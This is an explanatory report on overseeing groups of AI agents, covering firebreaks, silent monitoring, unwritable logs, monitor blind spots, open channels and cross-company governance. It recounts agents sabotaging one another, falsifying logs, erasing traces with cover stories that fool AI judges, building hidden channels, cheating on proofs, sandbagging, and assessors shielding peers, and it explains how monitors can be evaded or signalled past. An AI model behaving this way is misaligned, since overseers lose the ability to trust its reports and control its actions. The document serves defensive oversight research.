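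A firebreak makes it harder for agents to plot together, because they have to agree on who does what. But an outsider who has already planned what each agent will do doesn't need them to communicate, and benefits if none of them can see what the others are doing.

Agents can also cause harm together that none of them intends. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system that could handle only a few at a time. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Retrying is sensible when only one agent does it, and no agent could tell from its own requests that the group was blocking itself.

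In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had instructions to translate the same program into a different language, and at first none knew about the others. When their work disappeared, they concluded that someone was sabotaging them, locked one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, often after the agents left messages and realised that their instructions conflicted. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A firebreak that blocked the messages but left the shared program would have prevented the truces but not the fights, because agents working on the same system still see the effects of one another's work when they can't see one another.

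Some problems are visible only in statistics. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that long-term oversight often relies on data combined over days or weeks, for example to check whether an AI system treats different groups of people fairly. Suppose 100 copies of a model each decide on 20 loan applications, ten from each of two groups, and overall they approve 60% of one group and 50% of the other. A typical copy's record would show six approvals for one group and five for the other, which could easily be chance. Across all 2,000 applications, the gap would be about 4.5 times the size of a typical chance difference.

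A group of agents may also have abilities that none of its members has. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a financial report. One agent finds the news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses trends, and a coordinator combines the results. Testing each agent alone would not reveal what the group can do. The researchers therefore suggest tracking which tasks groups can solve that their members can't, and looking for stable clusters of agents that work together closely. They also warn of the "problem of many hands", where so many agents contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say which is responsible.

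An overseer with access to every cell could look for all of these patterns, even if the agents couldn't. This is harder when the agents belong to different companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that failures between such agents can be beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

### The wall before September 2001

The best-known case of a barrier that hindered oversight is what officials called "the wall" between US intelligence investigators and prosecutors. It resulted from rules the Justice Department issued in 1995 on what the investigators could share with prosecutors. At the time, intelligence investigators could get secret surveillance warrants from a special court without meeting the usual standards for a criminal case, and the rules were meant to keep prosecutors from using these warrants as a shortcut.

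The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, found that officials almost immediately misunderstood and misapplied the rules on contact between FBI agents and prosecutors. In practice, barriers also grew between the FBI's own intelligence and criminal agents, even those on the same squad.

In late August 2001, the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, who had links to al-Qaeda, was probably in the United States. A criminal investigator working on the bombing of the warship USS Cole asked to join the search for him, but an FBI analyst told him that the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations, known as "the wall", did not allow it. The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved was confused about the rules, and that the investigator could have joined. The search went to one intelligence agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism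 lead before. Two weeks later, Mihdhar was among the hijackers of the plane that hit the Pentagon. The commission thought that finding him might have disrupted the plot.

In its 2004 report, the commission criticised the need-to-know principle because it assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need what information. The commission recommended rewarding agencies for sharing. A company that decides which agents may see one another makes the same assumption. Its rules may also restrict agents more than it intended. An agent told not to discuss its work with other agents might conclude that it shouldn't report them to a human either, so its instructions should say that it may.

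The case against sharing information too widely became stronger in 2010, when the army analyst Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. Manning had access to the cables through a network that the government had opened to more users after 2001. The State Department responded by disconnecting its cable database from that network, and in 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to improve their defences against leaks by insiders.

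Sharing information also doesn't guarantee that anyone will combine it. In December 2009, a passenger tried to blow up a plane to Detroit. A White House review found that intelligence analysts had access to the information they needed to uncover the plot but had not connected it. Anthropic's groups of four failed at an earlier stage, because many of their agents never shared the decisive facts.

The comparison with AI agents fails in several ways. The wall separated investigators from one another, while a firebreak separates the agents under investigation. The wall more closely resembles the gap at OpenAI between the staff who had seen the message board and those who decided to restart the tests. The risks of sharing also differ. Governments feared that someone would leak the files, and had little reason to think that an investigator who read about a crime would commit it. Preventing that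 kind of imitation among agents is one of the main reasons to have a firebreak. The criminal investigator in 2001 wanted to help and protested when the analyst refused, whereas many agents see misconduct and say nothing. A company can also give the overseer a complete record of everything its agents do, which no office had in 2001.

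## Letting overseers see what agents cannot

A company that keeps its agents from seeing one another's activity still needs a way to notice misbehavior. The main proposal is one-way visibility, in which only the overseer sees what every agent does. Agents can't copy cheating they don't see, and the company doesn't have to rely on them to report one another, which most models rarely did in Ozer and colleagues' tests. But this approach depends heavily on the monitor, the only part of the system that reads every agent's activity.

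### Silent monitoring

Lu calls the strict version silent monitoring. The monitor collects records of actions, tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. It must not question an agent, change its inputs or rewards, or save findings anywhere the agent can read them.

Suppose the code agent leaves a note for other agents in the package cache. The monitor alerts a human evaluator but changes nothing for the code agent, so the evaluator can see whether it writes again or another agent answers. During a test, Lu would let this continue inside a contained environment. The run has to stop once it could affect real systems or people, exceeds the agreed limits, or becomes too hard to monitor. In everyday use, a company would block the note.

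Some evidence suggests that a monitor catches more when models don't know about it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Li and colleagues instructed models to underperform on purpose while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. Of the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models did not know about it and 16–36% when they did. The researchers also instructed the models that knew to hide from the monitor, so knowledge alone may explain only part of the increase. But nobody told those models what the monitor checked, and telling them would probably have made it miss more.

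Agents may still work out that someone is watching. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests "honeypot evaluations", in which a company tells its agents that nobody is monitoring them and checks whether they behave differently. If they do, their good behaviour depends partly on the monitor.

### Logs that agents can neither read nor write

A monitor can't detect activity that is missing from its records. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to cheat in Harbor, a widely used framework for testing AI agents. They had several AI models devise attacks and another model carry them out, and found that agents could edit their own logs. In one attack, an agent trained its model on forbidden data, erased the traces and wrote a cover story. This fooled an AI judge that inspected all the agent's files.

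The researchers then built an extension called Breakwater, which records the agent's actions and stated reasoning in an external log that the agent can neither read nor write. Breakwater also stops programs the agent left running and blocks unauthorised calls to other models. It caught all 22 listed attacks that had beaten plain Harbor and all six that had beaten Harbor with a judge. These attacks targeted the older framework, so the result is weaker evidence of how Breakwater would perform against an attacker that studied it first. Zhou and colleagues also left out attacks on communication between agents, because their benchmark had none.

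For a firebreak, it matters both that agents can't write to the log and that they can't read it. Agents that can write to a log can falsify it, and at least 96 of OpenAI's agents falsified part of their own record in July 2026. A shared log that agents could read would be just as damaging, because it would show each agent everything the others had done.

People with access to the log could also change it later. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes computing a short digital fingerprint of each record and storing it outside the system. Any later change to the record would produce a different fingerprint. In the paper's example, a human analyst approves a repair to a cloud system before an agent carries it out, and the fingerprints would help an auditor check that the approval came first. Fingerprinting would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from communicating, as the paper acknowledges.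 It also protects only records that the system captured before anyone tampered with them.

### What a monitor does to cell size

In the previous section's toy model, agents in a large cell might report an offender, but an offender could also affect more of them. If a monitor catches 90% of cases before they spread, whatever the size of the cell, every expected number in the model falls to a tenth.

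| Agents in the cell | Expected agents affected, if independent | With the monitor | Expected agents affected, if copies act together | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.86 | 49.0 | 4.90 |
| 200 | 3.6 | 0.36 | 196.0 | 19.60 |

Without a monitor, a cell would need more than 400 agents, all deciding independently, to do as well as one isolated agent with a monitor. The company can therefore keep its cells as small as the work allows, rather than building large ones in the hope that one of the agents will report.

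The tenfold improvement depends on the monitor catching 90% of cases. A monitor that misses 36%, the worst figure in Li and colleagues' experiment, cuts the expected harm by a factor of less than three. The catch rate will also vary with the kind of misbehaviour. Attacks split among several agents, like those in Makins and colleagues' study, are easy to miss unless the monitor checks activity across cells as well as within them.

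### The monitor as a link between cells

A monitor that reads every cell could itself spread problems between them, like the shared agent in the contagion example, except that the monitor belongs to all the cells. It can do this only if what it reads influences it and what it writes reaches the agents.

Monitors are often AI models, and the text they read can influence them. In some of Zhou and colleagues' attacks, the agent placed an innocent explanation of its actions in files the judge had to read, and the judge accepted it. The agent did not hide anything or tamper with the judge's software. An explanation that works in one cell may work in all of them, so a single weakness could leave the whole company unprotected. Anderson considers it unclear whether ideas that spread among agents can also reach monitors.

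FIDES, the Microsoft system described earlier, suggests a partial solution in which the monitor can return only a short answer in a fixed form. A monitor limited to "suspicious" or "not suspicious" can still be wrong, but it can't pass on a persuasive message. The company could start a fresh copy of the monitor for each cell and have an ordinary program combine the results. For instance, that program could add up the customer records that all the agents had copied, to catch a group whose members each stay under the limit.

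The overseer's warnings can also leak information between agents. If the overseer tells the mail agent about a cheat that the code agent found, the mail agent learns that the cheat exists and perhaps how it works. Stopping the code agent can also reveal something, because the shared server suddenly speeds up. The company can limit the leak by sending every agent the same notice at the same time each day, chosen from a short list that includes a notice for days with nothing new. A general warning that agents receive before they start carries no information about their peers, and a similar warning worked very well against the self-spreading ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied.

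### Monitors that share the agents' faults

A monitor built on the same model as the agents may overlook the same things they do. Mahran cites Goel and colleagues, who found that an AI judge gives higher scores to a model whose mistakes resemble its own. Anderson argues that a monitor should always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different model family.

The danger is greatest when many agents fail from a common cause. Suppose 200 isolated copies misread the same sentence in their instructions and start cheating. If a monitor misses 10% of cases at random, it will almost certainly catch some of the 200, and the overseer will look into the rest. But if it always misses one in ten kinds of misbehaviour, there is a 10% chance that it catches none of them.

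Using a different model as the monitor may not stop it from protecting the agents it monitors. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) applies the peer-preservation experiments to companies that have one agent assess another. The assessor may not give an accurate review if it infers that a negative one could get the other agent shut down. A company could withhold what happens after a negative report, but the monitor might still infer it.

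Mahran shows that a second monitor can add nothing to the first. He describes each monitor by its partition, which groups together the situations the monitor can't tell apart. The combined partition of several monitors, which he calls the join, groups two situations together only if none of the monitors can tell them apart. Under his join criterion, a new monitor improves the join if and only if it distinguishes at least one pair of situations that no existing monitor can.

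In one possible run, the code agent works honestly. In another, it cheats on the automatic check. In a third, it does honest work but leaves a message in the package cache.

| Monitors in use | Runs they can't tell apart |
|---|---|
| One that reads the finished code | Honest run and message |
| Two identical ones that read the finished code | Honest run and message |
| One that reads a log of package requests | Honest run and cheat |
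| One that reads the code and one that reads the log | None |

Adding the log reader helps because it can distinguish a pair that the code reader cannot, even though it is no better at making distinctions on its own. Adding a copy of the code reader would not distinguish anything new.

The criterion has practical limits, since a monitor that can tell two runs apart may still fail to raise an alarm. Real monitors also miss some things by chance, and a second reading can catch those. Mahran treats what a monitor can distinguish as fixed, so by that standard repeated readings by one monitor add nothing. The criterion therefore applies to blind spots that remain however often the monitor reads. Even different monitors can rely on the same false information, so Lu warns that agreement between them does not prove an action safe.

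Mahran uses the same approach to work out what an agent can hide when it controls one of the overseer's sources. Suppose the agent can write anything in its own transcript but can't change the package log. It can pass off the message run as an honest one only if all the sources it doesn't control look the same in both cases. The package log looks different, so the overseer can detect the false transcript by comparing it with the log. Asking the agent to explain itself adds no protection, because the agent controls the explanation too.

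If the agent instead signals by slowing down the server, the package log looks the same whether or not the agent signals, so the false transcript works. To detect the signal, the overseer would also need a record of the server's load. Logs should therefore cover the resources agents share, including those nobody thinks of as a means of communication.

### Findings that never reach the agents

Lu acknowledges that the findings from silent monitoring don't correct the agents. If the code agent has misunderstood a rule, it will keep breaking the rule until someone stops it.

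Telling agents they are wrong doesn't always work either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a group of agents that shared a file system. One of them imagined a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The rest took the file as evidence that the list had been real and was now corrupted, and they all tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them there had never been a list. Deleting the file and starting fresh agents would probably have been quicker than trying to correct the existing ones.

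Under silent monitoring, overseers correct problems mainly by stopping and restarting agents. This takes some care because an agent may already have given work to another agent, scheduled a task for later, or saved instructions that a new run will read. Lu recommends recording everything each agent starts, so that the overseer can cancel all of it and withdraw the agent's access. A separate verifier then checks that nothing is still running. If the records are incomplete, the overseer may have to stop unrelated work too.

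A monitor's findings can also reach later agents through training. A company that penalises whatever its monitor flags is in effect teaching its next models to avoid being flagged. Anderson argues that adding another AI grader won't stop bad behaviour that still earns high rewards, because models will learn to do it more subtly.

Published incident reports can also show agents which channels worked and which monitors were off, though more slowly, because the reports can end up in training data. Anderson doubts that filtering will keep everything out, since a model that had some exposure to the events could pass on traces of them in text it writes for training. But other companies need this information to close the same gaps, and agents in several places have found such channels anyway. It seems better to publish what went wrong and how to fix it, and to withhold only the details of how the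 current monitors work.

### Giving agents a permitted channel

If agents keep building hidden channels, some researchers would instead have a company give them an open one and monitor it.

Agents keep building them. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes another case from mid-June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were looking things up on the web for a task, and were supposed to be able to read pages but not write to them. They found a way to write to an obscure German wiki using only their read access, and left 18,000 posts there. They pooled their answers and shared ways around their restrictions.

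The main evidence for an open channel comes from a Google DeepMind experiment that was not designed to test one. The researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library. The system added every proof that passed an automatic grader to the library. The agents' instructions forbade cheating.

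After 57 minutes, the group had legitimately solved 37 problems. Then one agent discovered it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which turned an unproven claim into a trivial one without changing its text. Other agents found the false proofs in the library, worked out the trick and wrote it into their own notes. Within another 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

| What the agents did | Share of the 100 agents |
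|---|---|
| Used the trick and ignored the rule | 9% |
| Hesitated or refused, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

The agents that objected had no instructions to do so. They audited the library, warned others, filed bug reports and proposed repairs. One confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, and posted a warning on the public board. But these agents could not remove a false proof, and their complaints went to a feedback line that nobody read during the run.

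The DeepMind researchers concluded that developers should give agents "explicit, transparent, and auditable communication primitives", basic tools for sending messages that both people and other agents can check. They also recommended graduated penalties and a way to settle disputes. Clark adds that the overseer could use these channels to watch for deception and perhaps to intervene.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* goes further, arguing that cutting off communication would have removed the agents' audit without preventing the cheating. This argument is only partly convincing. A firebreak would not have stopped the first agent, which found the flaw by itself. But other agents learned the trick from the library, and some that had hesitated cheated after seeing their peers rewarded for it. Each problem also went permanently to whoever solved it first,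 so honest agents could see that they were running out of problems to solve. Without the library, fewer agents would probably have cheated, though the first could have claimed many of the problems alone. A monitor that read the accepted proofs could also have done the audit instead of the agents.

*The Troy Moment* (2026) offers a smaller piece of evidence in favour. It gave agents working on the same software a shared board and no rules about what to post. In one example, an agent posted a diagnosis pointing to a specific line of code, and others checked it for themselves. An agent running on Claude Fable then reminded the group of the task's limits and escalated the problem. This single run was chosen as an illustration, so it shows that agents can police one another on an open board but not how often they do.

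Nobody has shown that an open channel stops agents from building hidden ones. OpenAI even believes that its models improvised tools partly because it trained them with an official one. An open channel can also carry hidden messages. Companies can make this harder by replacing free text with fixed forms. *VST* (2026) describes a system in which agents search for trading signals and send every message as a structured record that an auditor can replay. But a form with five fields, each with two equally acceptable values, can still carry five hidden bits.

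Combining the two approaches looks better than using either alone. The DeepMind system could have held each accepted proof until a monitor had checked it, which would have kept the library useful and slowed the trick down. Slowing it matters because the DeepMind agents finished the problem set in less than the 30 minutes that OpenAI's new rules give staff to check a severe alert.

Agents that don't need one another's work could have a channel that only people can read. *AI assistants should have a direct line to their developers* proposes something similar for assistants that can't tell what their developers intended. An agent behind a firebreak could use such a line to report a faulty test without showing other agents how to exploit it. DeepMind's feedback line was meant for this, and it shows that such a line is useful only if someone reads the reports.

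### When the agents belong to different companies

So far, one company has owned all the agents and been able to read all their records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, distinguishes that situation from two harder ones.

| Tier | Example | Who can see the agents' activity | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One company's coding agents | The company sees all of it | The company |
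| Federated governance | A marketplace with agreed rules | Each company sees its own agents, and shares what the rules require | Each company, and the shared body within the rules |
| Open environments | Agents that meet on the public internet | Each company sees only its own agents | Each company, for its own agents only |

During the attack on Hugging Face, nobody had all the evidence. Hugging Face could see an intruder and OpenAI had the intruder's transcripts, but OpenAI did not connect the transcripts to the intrusion until a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

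In a federated system, the agreement can require every member to monitor its agents and share the relevant data. The shared body can then look for signs of collusion, such as prices that move together, and trigger a circuit breaker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of keeping records consistent across companies to whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents.

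However, sharing data could make collusion easier. If the marketplace sent each member the others' monitoring data, colluding agents could use it to police one another, as bidders can when a government announces every offer. The data should therefore go only to the shared body, so that visibility between companies is one-way. Members may also have little reason to report honestly, since a company profits when its agents keep prices high. Fingerprints like those in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* could help. A member could submit them daily without revealing the records, and an investigator could later use them to check that nobody had altered the records.

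No such body exists on the open internet. A company can restrict its agents to narrow goals and few tools, or let them deal only with agents that can prove they follow the same voluntary standards. The second option needs identity registers and reputation systems that are not yet widely available. It is also vulnerable to false identities, because one agent posing as 20 could make misbehaviour look common enough to set off a cascade among agents that respond to how many others misbehave. For now, most companies will probably have to restrict what outside agents can show their own agents.

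### Legal duties to log and oversee

The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Other articles require the companies that supply and use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard its output and stop it.

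These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act itself lists, including hiring and credit. The later date covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

One-way visibility is compatible with both articles, which require that people can oversee a system but not that agents can see one another. But the Act would have little effect in most of the cases described here. Agents that check invoices or repair a website would probably not count as high-risk. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, and this exemption probably covers the runs in which OpenAI's agents found one another.
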